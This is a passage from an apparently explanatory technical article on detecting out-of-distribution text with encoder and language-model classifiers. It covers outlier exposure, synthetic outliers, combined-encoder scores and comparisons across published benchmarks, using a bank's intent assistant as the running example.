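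To check that lost features were the cause, Chen and colleagues tried three existing methods for protecting pretrained features during fine-tuning. The most effective, training the output layer first and then the whole model, cut the background-shift error from 81.0% to 60.3% but raised the error on unsupported classes from 33.9% to 41.6%. This supports their explanation, but the result is still far from the frozen encoder's.

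Their own solution, GNOME, keeps both encoders. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each space, standardises both using ID validation examples, and averages them:

GNOME(x) = ½ [ (M_pre(x) − m_pre) / s_pre + (M_ft(x) − m_ft) / s_ft ]

M_pre and M_ft are the distances in the pretrained and fine-tuned spaces, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on the validation examples. Suppose the bank's validation messages have a mean distance of 800 in the pretrained space, with a standard deviation of 40, and 300 in the fine-tuned space, with a standard deviation of 100. A pasted news article with distances of 1,000 and 320 scores ½(5 + 0.2) = 2.6. An unsupported banking request with distances of 810 and 900 scores ½(0.25 + 6) = 3.1. An ordinary message scores about 0. Without the standardisation, the error on background shift was about seven points higher.

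GNOME's average error across the eight benchmarks was 36.5%, against 44.6% for the best single-encoder method in the main comparison, the margin loss with Mahalanobis distance, although GNOME does not have the best score in either column. Running two models does not by itself explain the benefit, because averaging two classifiers fine-tuned from different random seeds left the error at 56.1%. Better pooling closes much of the gap with less computation. When Chen and colleagues averaged the tokens of the first and last layers, the frozen encoder alone reached 41.8%.

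Detection also depends on the choice of encoder. Frozen Mahalanobis distance accepted 60.6% of background-shift inputs with BERT-base and 58.7% with RoBERTa-large, about twice the figure for RoBERTa-base. A developer who can run only the fine-tuned model might use embeddings from its earlier layers. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), which uses an encoder for program code, the best fine-tuned configuration nearly matched the best frozen one (mean AUROC 0.735 against 0.739). The OOD signal was strongest in layers 3 to 5, and fine-tuning weakened it in the last three layers.

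### A rule by type of shift

If the main worry is text from another source, style or task, a frozen encoder with a distance score is the better starting point, and it needs no training. If the main worry is unsupported requests written like the supported ones, as at the bank, it is better to fine-tune on labelled intents and measure distance in the fine-tuned space. When both are likely, or nobody knows which to expect, GNOME is the safer choice if the system can run a second pass, and the margin loss is the alternative if not.

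The advice on fine-tuning, the margin loss and GNOME rests on experiments with BERT and RoBERTa. The advice to keep the encoder frozen has better support from generative models, since *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) also reports perfect far-OOD detection without fine-tuning.

Larger frozen models may also weaken the case for fine-tuning to detect unsupported requests. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, computed a one-mean Mahalanobis distance on averaged hidden states for CLINC150. AUROC was 0.791 with frozen BERT, 0.856 with the generative model Qwen3-0.6B and 0.903 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.821 for the best BERT adapted without intent labels. They did not include a classifier fine-tuned on the intents, but the RoBERTa that Podolskiy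 and colleagues trained that way reached 0.984 on the same dataset in a separate test. Fine-tuning still looks worthwhile for a bank that already has labelled intents.

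## Training the detector on outliers, collected or generated

Nearly all the detectors described so far learn only from in-distribution examples. A developer who has or can generate OOD text can train on that as well. For instance, the bank may have messages that its assistant misclassified and its staff answered by hand.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the classifier's loss. On labelled ID examples, the classifier minimises cross-entropy as usual. On text from an auxiliary set of outliers, it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes:

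L = mean_ID [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · mean_aux [ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) ]

Here p_k is the softmax probability of class k, y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ is the weight of the new term. The second term is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With three classes, an outlier with logits of 4, 1 and 0 contributes 2.40, and one with equal logits contributes 1.10. For the first outlier, training lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.60, the difference between its class's probability and 1/3, and raises the other two logits. The developer can then use MSP as before, because outliers now tend to have a low MSP.

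For text, Hendrycks and colleagues used small recurrent networks, a type of model older than the transformer. They trained each one for five epochs on its ID data, then for two more with the extra term and λ = 1. The outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The test used ten other collections, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs:

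| ID data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outliers | ID text flagged when 90% of OOD text is caught, MSP | Same, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC, questions of 50 types | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST, movie-review sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

None of the test sets came from Wikipedia, so the detectors learned something more general than how to recognise it. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg made little difference. On movie reviews, the AUROC was 0.901 with the books and 0.893 with Wikipedia.

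These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had no pretraining and started from a weak baseline. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers later reached about 0.88 on movie-review sentences using MSP and no outliers, though the test sets only partly overlapped. Pretraining alone may therefore provide much of the improvement that outlier exposure gave in 2018.

When there are many classes, the negative of the second loss term works better than 1 − MSP as a score after this training. It takes every class's probability into account. On a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, switching to this score cut the share of ID images flagged from 28.2% to 19.6%, with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images.

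Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a language model of newspaper text to make uniform next-word predictions on Wikipedia sentences. With the cutoff set to catch 90% of text from other sources, the share of newspaper passages wrongly flagged fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. This training is useful for a model used only for detection, but it would ruin one that also has to generate text.

### Energy margins and an "other" class

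Liu and colleagues, who applied the energy score to ordinary classifiers, replace the uniform target with two margins:

L_energy = mean_ID [ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² ] + mean_aux [ max(0, m_out − E(x′))² ]

The developer chooses m_in and m_out, with m_in lower than m_out, and adds a weighted L_energy to the cross-entropy. Suppose m_in is −8 and m_out is −4. An ID message with an energy of −6 is 2 above its margin and contributes 4 to L_energy. An outlier at −5 is 1 below its margin and contributes 1, while an outlier at −3 contributes nothing.

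The margin term directly sets the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy alone does not constrain. But it adds two settings to choose, and suitable values depend on the number of classes and the size of the logits.

A simpler design gives the classifier one extra output, "other", and labels every outlier with it. The probability of "other" is the OOD score. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less competitive than training the classifier to predict a uniform distribution over the existing classes for outliers.

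The extra output can also reduce accuracy on the main task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to label news-site comments as toxic or not, and compared adding a third class with training a separate binary detector on the same outliers. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of ID comments, the three-way model accepted 10.2% of movie-review sentences and the separate detector accepted 8.1%. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, the three-way model accepted 12.7% and the separate detector 14.5%. The toxicity classifier's accuracy stayed at 92.0% with the separate detector, while the three-way models scored 90.0% and 89.3%. A separate detector is therefore the better choice for a bank that has already tested its intent classifier, because it cannot change the intent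 predictions.

### An outlier set shapes the boundary only where its examples lie

Suppose a detector for the bank sees three features of a message, each 0 or 1: whether it reads like a customer's request, whether it is about banking, and whether it mentions a task the bank supports. A supported request is (1, 1, 1). The developer has three candidate outlier sets:

- sentences from the web, (0, 0, 0)
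- requests to other services, such as flight bookings, (1, 0, 0)
- unsupported banking requests, such as mortgage applications, (1, 1, 0)

A linear detector that separates two points by the widest margin uses only the features in which they differ, and weights those equally. If the score is 0 for supported requests and 1 for the training outliers, the three detectors give these results:

| Input | Trained on web text | Trained on other services | Trained on unsupported banking |
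|---|---|---|---|
| "My card has gone missing" (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedia sentence (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Book me a flight to Rome" (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| "Can I apply for a mortgage?" (1, 1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| News report on replacing lost cards (0, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector trained on web text accepts the mortgage request, and the one trained on other services scores it exactly 0.5. Only the third detector clearly catches it, but it ignores style, so it scores the news report like a customer's message. A real network trained on web text may do worse than the first column suggests. If style alone separates web text from customer requests, the network can minimise its loss without using topic, and the mortgage request then scores 0.

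Hendrycks and colleagues trained an image classifier for 365 kinds of scene with general photographs as outliers, and its average AUROC over eight OOD sets rose from 0.665 to 0.906. On one of the eight, a near-OOD set of photographs of 69 kinds of scene missing from the 365, the AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631.

They also report that text outliers work significantly better after preprocessing brings them closer to the in-distribution text, because otherwise the network may find easy cues that tell the two apart. But close outliers alone are not enough. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection on the hardest images but made it slightly worse on inputs such as random noise.

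The variety of the outliers matters as well as their closeness to the ID data. With ten image classes as ID, the average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with outliers from 10 other classes to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The total number of outliers mattered less, since 50,000 images worked almost as well as 80 million.

The sensible choice for the bank is a mixture of outliers. Unsupported banking requests are the most useful per example but are scarce. Requests to other services are easy to find, since nine of CLINC150's ten domains are not banking, and web text takes almost no effort to collect.

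### Making outliers from the reference data

A developer with no outliers can build some out of the ID examples. The cheapest method mixes the embeddings of two messages from different classes:

h̃ = αh_i + (1 − α)h_j, with α between 0 and 1

In the earlier example with class centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0), equal mixing gives points near (3, 0). It never gives a point such as (0, 2), because a mixture always lies between the two embeddings it combines. Mixing therefore suits unsupported requests that combine features of known intents, but it doesn't help with text that differs from all of them in the same way. A mixture can also land on a third intent. If transfers sit at 0, failed transfers at 3 and refunds at 6 on a line, an equal mixture of a transfer and a refund is labelled an outlier but falls in the middle of the failed transfers. The developer can discard mixtures that fall within the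 normal distance of any class mean, but can't check mixtures by reading them, because they have no text.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, make outliers by hiding the words that matter most to the class:

1. Fine-tune an encoder on the ID classes, and compute the class means and shared covariance for the Mahalanobis distance.
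2. For each training message, rank the tokens by how much attention the first token's hidden state pays to them in the encoder.
3. Mask the top-ranked token, recompute the message's distance, and repeat with the next token.
4. Stop when the distance exceeds the largest distance of any training message in its class, and keep the masked text as an outlier.

For example, "I lost my card yesterday" might have a distance of 150, while the largest distance in its class is 400. Masking "lost" raises the distance to 310, and masking "card" as well raises it to 520, which is above 400, so "I … my … yesterday" becomes the outlier. Kim and colleagues then retrain the encoder with cross-entropy and the margin loss from the previous section, treating the outliers as an extra class in the margin loss. They fill the masked positions with random words during training to make the outliers more varied. This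 raised the AUROC on a small version of CLINC150 from 0.963 to 0.975.

The following table gives the share of OOD inputs that Mahalanobis distance accepts with RoBERTa-base when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which differ only in the masked outliers:

| ID → OOD | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Margin loss with masked outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 → out-of-scope requests | 12.7% | 11.2% | 12.3% |
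| CLINC150, 50 examples per intent → out-of-scope requests | 17.6% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.5% | 60.2% | 36.8% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 51.7% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Five news topics → 36 others | 68.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Only one gain is large, and it disappears when the encoder is BERT. There, the detector trained with masked outliers accepted 90% of the Yelp reviews, about the same as the detectors trained without them. On SST-2, choosing the words to mask by attention rather than at random raised the AUROC only from 0.920 to 0.928. The way the training uses the outliers had a bigger effect, since pushing predictions on them towards uniform, as in outlier exposure, gave only 0.857.

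The stopping rule has a drawback for near-OOD text. It is based on the assumption that real OOD inputs lie farther out than every ID example, so it never creates an outlier among the ID messages, where many unsupported requests lie. For example, in Kim and colleagues' results for IMDB film reviews, the average distance was about 1,440 for ordinary test reviews, 2,580 for the OOD set, which consisted of reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, and 4,600 for the masked outliers. The resulting detector had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the edited reviews, although it is debatable whether those should count as OOD, since each still expresses a clear positive or negative opinion.

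Kim and colleagues did not compare masked outliers with real ones, so their results don't show how much a bank would gain by collecting real outliers.

### Asking a language model to write them

Abbas and colleagues do make that comparison. They generate outliers with Llama 3 70B Instruct. For near-OOD text, they give the model ID examples and prompt it to write new text from the same domain but outside the known classes. ID examples would be poor guides for far-OOD text, so they first prompt the model for a few seed examples from the other domain, then include those seeds in a second prompt for more. They then remove invalid, very long, very short, low-quality and repetitive outputs.

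For the bank, a near-OOD prompt would list the supported intents with sample messages and ask for other messages that a customer might plausibly send but that fit none of those intents. A far-OOD prompt would first ask for a few questions to a clinic or an airline, for example.

They trained the detector on about 6,000 examples, with roughly equal numbers in each class. One ID set was the toxicity data from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites. The other held questions and answers about unethical behaviour from BeaverTails, a collection for testing the safety of language models. They compared the generated outliers with real ones taken from the same dataset as the test, which is an ideal that a developer rarely has. They also ran four scores that need no outliers, including MSP and energy. Each figure is the share of OOD text accepted when the detector accepts 95%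 of ID text:

| ID → OOD | Best of four scores, no outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments → maths word problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments → movie-review sentences | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments → ToxiGen | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behaviour → sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical behaviour → discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

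The generated outliers work as well as real ones on maths problems but fall behind them as the OOD text gets closer to the ID text. In the last two rows, a detector trained on generated outliers still accepts more than half of the OOD text. A smaller generator, Llama 3 8B, did only a little worse than the 70B model (13.6% on movie reviews and 18.8% on ToxiGen).

Two features of the experiment favour the method. First, the four scores that use no outliers all depend on the classifier's output, and none measures distance in embedding space. Mahalanobis distance on a frozen encoder's embeddings often separates text from another domain perfectly, so a developer may not need any outliers to catch maths problems. Second, the researchers generated separate outliers for each kind of OOD text, so the prompt writers knew what kind of text the detector would be tested on. The researchers partly addressed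 this by training on imitations of ToxiGen and of the maths problems, then testing on Python programming problems. The detector caught all the programming problems at the same cutoff. But maths and code are both easy to tell from reader comments, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch unexpected near-OOD requests.

Some of the misses do no harm, because the detector still gave the right toxicity label to 111 of the 145 ToxiGen statements that it mistook for ordinary comments.

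### How generated outliers go wrong

A generator may write text that is in scope. If the bank's prompt asks for unsupported requests and the model writes "Why was I charged twice?", the detector learns to reject a question that the bank can answer. Some of the crowd workers who wrote CLINC150's out-of-scope questions made the same mistake. Mislabelled outliers cause more false alarms on valid messages, usually in a few intents. In the fourth row of the table above, accuracy on the ID task was 83.5% without outliers, 73.5% with real outliers and 68.9% with generated ones. Abbas and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between the two kinds of text, but mislabelled outliers could also lower accuracy.

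Their filters check quality and length but don't explicitly test scope. A developer can add a scope test by finding each generated message's nearest reference message and having a person read the closest pairs. Automatically deleting all generated messages that are close to a reference message would also remove correctly labelled near-OOD messages, which are the most useful outliers in the set.

The detector can also learn the generator's style. When every ID message comes from customers and every outlier from a language model, polished grammar and typical phrases are enough to separate them. A detector that relies on style scores almost perfectly on held-out generated outliers but poorly on real ones. A similar problem occurred with images when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of ID images as outliers. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting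 anything else. The results of Abbas and colleagues cannot be due to style alone, since most of their OOD test sets contain human-written text. The exception is ToxiGen, which a language model wrote, so a detector that had only learned to recognise machine-written text would do well on it.

Developers usually fix this by having the same model reword some supported requests, labeling the results ID, and adding them to the training data, so that style doesn't distinguish ID from OOD requests. If the detector flags reworded requests it wasn't trained on, it is still relying on style.

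Generated outliers tend to be repetitive. A thousand answers to a single prompt may contain two hundred versions of a question about mortgages and none about inheritance, and adding more text from the same prompt barely changes the results. Seed examples, a filter for repetition, and separate prompts for many topics all help. To check coverage, the developer can leave one topic out of the training outliers and test on it. If coverage is good, detection on that topic should fall only a little.

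### How much outlier data helps

Hofmann and colleagues measured the benefit of outliers by adding them to AP-OOD, the detector that pools a text's tokens separately along each learned direction. If d²(x) is the AP-OOD distance, they interpret exp(−d²) as the probability that x is ID and train with

L = (1/(N + N′)) [ Σ_ID d²(x) − λ Σ_aux log(1 − exp(−d²(x′))) ]

for N reference texts and N′ outliers. The first sum pulls reference texts in and the second pushes outliers away. An outlier at d² = 0.1 contributes 2.35 to the second sum and one at d² = 3 contributes 0.05, so outliers that the detector already places far away have almost no influence.

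In the summarisation test, with BBC articles as the reference set, the outliers came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the share of OOD texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of reference texts, using input embeddings:

| OOD text | AP-OOD, no outliers | AP-OOD, 10,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 12.9% | 0.05% |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 5.8% | 0.4% |
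| Reddit posts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 4.7% | 0.1% |

Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of outliers between these extremes and found that AUROC kept improving as the number grew. A detector needs more outliers when the OOD text is closer to the reference set. On Reddit posts and dialogues, eight outliers brought nearly every method they tried close to perfect. The exception was a relative Mahalanobis score that estimates its background covariance from the outliers and needs about a thousand of them to run. The large gains from thousands of outliers came on news articles, which resemble the reference set most.

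With 10,000 outliers available, the choice of detector matters much less. A plain binary classifier on the embeddings accepted an average of 0.97% of OOD texts, fewer than any detector trained without outliers, including AP-OOD. Even AP-OOD's result in the "no outliers" column depends partly on outliers, because the researchers used held-out C4 text to choose its settings.

More outlier data does not help everywhere. For the English–French translation model, 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, another web collection, had very different effects on different kinds of text:

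| OOD text | AP-OOD, no outliers | AP-OOD, 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| 2014 news test set | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Average of all eight sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

Average performance improves greatly, but the detector now misses more medical and legal text than it did before it was trained on outliers. Hofmann and colleagues warn that outliers unlike the text a system will receive can put the boundary in the wrong place. The training loss may also explain the decline, because it drops the logarithm that otherwise keeps every direction from shrinking. Directions that do not help separate web text from the reference set can then shrink, even if medical or legal text stands out along them. A developer who adds outliers should therefore compare the new detector with the old one on each kind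 of OOD text separately, since an average can hide a decline on the kind that matters most.

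## Choosing a method from benchmark results

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against a few others on datasets they picked. A developer choosing a method needs comparisons of many methods on the same data. Three studies provide this for text, but their results differ on which score is best, mostly because their test setups differ.

### Confidence against perplexity on 14 dataset pairs

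*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two detection scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. One is MSP (the top class's probability) from a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the ID data. The other is the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Twelve of the pairs differ mainly in source, and in the other two, the OOD texts come from classes held out of training. Perplexity did better when the source changed, and MSP did better on the held-out classes.

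This fits what each model learns. A classifier can ignore vocabulary and style that don't help predict the label, but a language model has to predict every word. A change of source therefore affects the language model's score throughout the text, while a new topic in a familiar style may affect it only at a few words.

Both scores generally failed on eight challenge sets, which contain examples written to expose weaknesses in language classifiers.

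The comparison includes no distance score, so a developer can't use it to see where Mahalanobis or kNN would rank. Each score also uses a different model, so it is hard to separate the effect of the score from the effect of using RoBERTa or GPT-2. The conclusion about held-out classes is based on only two pairs.

### Eight scores on one fine-tuned encoder

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, removed the second problem by computing every score from the same classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. They trained it five times per dataset with different random seeds and tested eight scores that need no OOD data and no retraining. Four of these have already come up: MSP, energy, ReAct (energy with the strongest activations capped) and kNN. The other four are:

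- GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradient at the output layer
- KL-matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class
- DICE, which drops the less important weights of the output layer
- ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of the ID data

In one set of tests, the ID data were headlines from seven news topics. The OOD data included headlines from ten other topics on the same site, and tweets. In another, the classifier learned to sort messages within one broad newsgroup area (computers, politics or sports), and the other two areas were OOD. In the last, two of three review datasets (IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp) served as OOD for the third. The table gives mean AUROCs, with the last two columns averaged over six pairs each:

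| Score | Held-out news topics | Tweets | Other newsgroup areas | Other review sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| ReAct | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| GradNorm | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| KL-matching | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| DICE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| kNN | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

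The two scores that compare embeddings with the ID data, kNN and ViM, performed best in all four columns. Energy beat MSP when the topic changed but had no advantage when only the source of the reviews changed.

ViM was less dependable than these averages suggest. When the ID data were headlines of about ten words and the OOD data were IMDB reviews of about 230 words, ViM scored 0.906, while kNN scored 0.998 and even MSP scored 0.966. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble when a model trained on short texts is given long ones.

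A person would recognise an ID headline with its words shuffled as broken text, but the best detection method, kNN, separated shuffled headlines from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. The classifier seems to depend mostly on which words appear and much less on their order, so a developer who needs to catch garbled input should test for it separately.

The benchmark leaves out Mahalanobis distance and frozen encoders, which matter most when choosing between a fine-tuned and a pretrained model. Each method's settings also come from its original paper, which in most cases used image data. DICE and KL-matching might do better with settings chosen for text.

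### Nineteen detectors without class labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, addressed a different situation, in which the developer has normal text but no labels for it. They treated one class in each of eight classification datasets as the anomaly and trained every detector on 70% of the remaining text. They tested the detectors on the other 30% plus the anomalies.

Sixteen of the 19 detectors apply an off-the-shelf anomaly detection algorithm to frozen embeddings, either from BERT or from text-embedding-3-large, a model that OpenAI offers through its API. The other three work on the text directly. Among these is DATE, which trains a transformer to spot replaced words in normal text and flags text on which it does badly. The table shows the best detector for each dataset, and the best one that used BERT embeddings:

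| Dataset | Anomalous class | Best detector | AUROC | Best with BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World news | LUNAR, OpenAI | 0.923 | 0.769 |
| BBC News | Entertainment | LUNAR, OpenAI | 0.973 | 0.932 |
| N24News | Food | LUNAR, OpenAI | 0.832 | 0.670 |
| Emotion | Fear | LUNAR, OpenAI | 0.933 | 0.589 |
| Yelp | Negative reviews | LUNAR, OpenAI | 0.945 | 0.657 |
| Movie reviews | Negative reviews | ECOD, OpenAI | 0.737 | 0.496 |
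| Email spam | Spam | DATE | 0.970 | 0.842 |
| SMS spam | Spam | DATE | 0.940 | 0.719 |

LUNAR is a small neural network that learns from the distances between a text and its nearest neighbours. ECOD measures how extreme each coordinate of a text's embedding is relative to normal values. The local outlier factor (LOF), which is the closest to the methods covered earlier, compares the density of texts around a given text with the density around its neighbours. On OpenAI embeddings, LOF scored 0.891 on AG News and 0.956 on BBC News.

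The choice of embedding often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On AG News, LUNAR gained 15 points from switching from BERT's embeddings to OpenAI's. OpenAI's embeddings have 3,072 dimensions and BERT's have 768, but size doesn't fully explain the gain. With OpenAI's embeddings compressed to 768 dimensions in a separate run, LUNAR still scored 0.890, compared with 0.790 on BERT. LOF lost most of its advantage over BERT after the same compression, scoring 0.798 compared with 0.771. LUNAR took about 0.38 seconds per text in total with OpenAI's embeddings, compared with 0.08 with BERT's.

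Li and colleagues suggest that DATE does best on short texts with telltale words, but their own figures don't fit this well. The Emotion dataset has texts as short as the SMS set and, by Li and colleagues' measure, more telltale words, but DATE reached only 0.629 on Emotion. The two datasets on which DATE won are both collections of spam, which may be the only thing they have in common.

The benchmark also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), but some of the numbers can't be right. On Yelp, where the test set has five normal reviews for each anomaly, ECOD has an AUROC of 0.598 and an AUPR of 0.864. The highest AUPR possible with that AUROC is about 0.65, which comes from ranking 59.8% of the anomalies above every normal review and the rest below every one. LUNAR's AUPR of 0.452 is too low for its AUROC of 0.945, which implies an AUPR of at least 0.57. No other mix of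 normal and anomalous reviews would reconcile both pairs of figures. The Emotion results conflict in the same way, so LUNAR's first places on these two datasets are doubtful. It still leads on three of the other six.

This benchmark is less useful to a bank with labelled intents, because none of the 19 detectors uses labels for the normal classes, and neither Mahalanobis distance nor plain kNN is included. Some of the anomalies are also odd choices for testing OOD detection. For example, negative film reviews count as anomalies, but they are not unfamiliar in the way an unsupported request is. BERT embeddings may score near chance on them only because a frozen encoder captures topic and style more than opinion.

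### Why the rankings disagree

Differences in the type of shift explain the most obvious disagreements between benchmark results. Perplexity beats MSP on one kind of dataset pair and loses to it on the other, and GradNorm does much better than MSP on newsgroup areas but much worse on review sources. A method's average score on a benchmark therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark includes.

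The gap between two detection scores can be much larger with a frozen encoder than with a fine-tuned one. On the news headlines that Uppaal and colleagues split by topic, kNN beat Mahalanobis by 27 points with the frozen encoder but only 5 after fine-tuning (0.925 against 0.877).

Small gaps between scores are often within the variation between training runs. With IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, Baran and colleagues report 0.760 for MSP and 0.749 for energy, with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.041 over five seeds, so these results don't show which method is better.

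Different research groups can also get quite different results for the same score on the same dataset pair. With SST-2 as ID and Yelp as OOD, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for MSP, while Baran and colleagues report 0.757 with a standard deviation of 0.022. Both studies used fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers with almost identical accuracy on SST-2 (93.8% and 93.9%). The seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the cause is probably a difference in the data or training.

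Training length probably explains another difference between published results. On IMDB against SST-2, kNN reached 0.978 in the Baran benchmark and 0.865 in the experiments by Uppaal and colleagues. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned for a fixed ten epochs and found that detection on this pair got worse as training went on. Baran and colleagues kept the model version that did best on validation data, which may have come from an earlier epoch.

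Access to labels matters too. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under a language model before and after fine-tuning on the reference text and uses no intent labels. The paper also reruns the label-based Mahalanobis detector of Podolskiy and colleagues on the same splits. On CLINC150, with Llama 2 7B as the language model, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.982 and the likelihood ratio 0.917. On SNIPS, the likelihood ratio scored higher, 0.993 to 0.978. Zhang and colleagues think labels help more on CLINC150 because it has 150 ID intents, while their SNIPS split has five. That is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

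The last difference is whether OOD data influenced a method before the test. Some methods use OOD data openly, for example by training on outliers. On a collection of text messages, the same likelihood ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866 when the developers had only normal messages, and 1.000 when they could also fine-tune the second model on spam. A support vector machine, a far simpler classifier, reached 0.997 when trained with spam. A table that mixes the two settings would mostly rank methods by whether they had access to spam before the test.

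Researchers may use OOD examples to choose a layer, a temperature or a value of k, or even to decide whether a high score should mean familiar or unfamiliar, and this can be easy to miss. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, and Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, points out that choosing the sign on labelled validation data makes a method semi-supervised. Baran and colleagues and the NLP-ADBench researchers avoided tuning on OOD examples by using published settings for every method, so neither benchmark shows how well a method does after careful tuning.

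### Test pairs that no longer separate the methods

Many papers use 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD. Several methods now get a perfect score on this pair:

| Detector | AUROC, 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa fine-tuned with cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B, likelihood ratio | 0.995 |
| Frozen RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 1.000 |
| Frozen RoBERTa, kNN | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood ratio | 1.000 |
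| Llama 2 13B, likelihood ratio | 1.000 |

A new method can at best tie with the last four. The two datasets are also easy to separate by text length alone. When Zhang and colleagues scored texts by their likelihood under Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.008, which means the score ranked nearly every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts backwards. They attribute this to length, since newsgroup messages are much longer than movie-review sentences and longer texts have lower likelihoods. Any score that closely tracks length will separate these datasets almost perfectly, in the right or wrong direction, regardless of what it captures about their content.

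By the figures above, a developer who relied on such a pair would choose the frozen encoder with Mahalanobis distance over the fine-tuned one, although the frozen encoder does far worse on held-out news topics. Most other pairs with 20 Newsgroups as ID and a different dataset as OOD have the same problem, and so do tests that use foreign-language text as OOD. With Baran and colleagues' headline classifier, five of the eight scores besides MSP detected foreign-language text with an AUROC of at least 0.978.

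ROSTD is close to its ceiling as well, with 0.994 for the likelihood ratio and 0.998 for Mahalanobis. SNIPS is nearly there.

Several tests still leave room between methods:

- **CLINC150 with its own out-of-scope requests.** Scores without labels range from 0.82 to 0.92 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Methods with labels are around 0.98, so this test is more useful for comparing detectors that have no labels.
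- **Held-out news topics.** The best of Baran and colleagues' eight scores reached 0.80.
- **Banking77 with half its intents held out.** Gulati and colleagues' results ran from 0.70 for BLOOD to 0.93 for their clustering method. This is the closest public test to the bank's problem.
- **SST-2 as ID against longer reviews.** The best score reached 0.87 on IMDB and 0.88 on Yelp, though length differs a great deal between these datasets too.

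### The score families side by side

No study tests all six families on the same data. The table below gives one AUROC per cell, with the datasets, to show which figures are comparable.

| Score | What it needs | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Labelled classes, class probabilities | 0.842, headlines → SST-2, Baran and colleagues | 0.742, held-out news topics, Baran and colleagues |
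| Energy | Labelled classes, logits | 0.926, headlines → SST-2, Baran and colleagues | 0.776, held-out news topics, Baran and colleagues |
| kNN | Hidden states, stored reference set; labels only to fine-tune | 0.964, headlines → SST-2, Baran and colleagues | 0.801, held-out news topics, Baran and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis | Hidden states, reference set; labels for class means | 0.990, 20 Newsgroups → IMDB, frozen, Uppaal and colleagues | 0.982, CLINC150, Zhang and colleagues |
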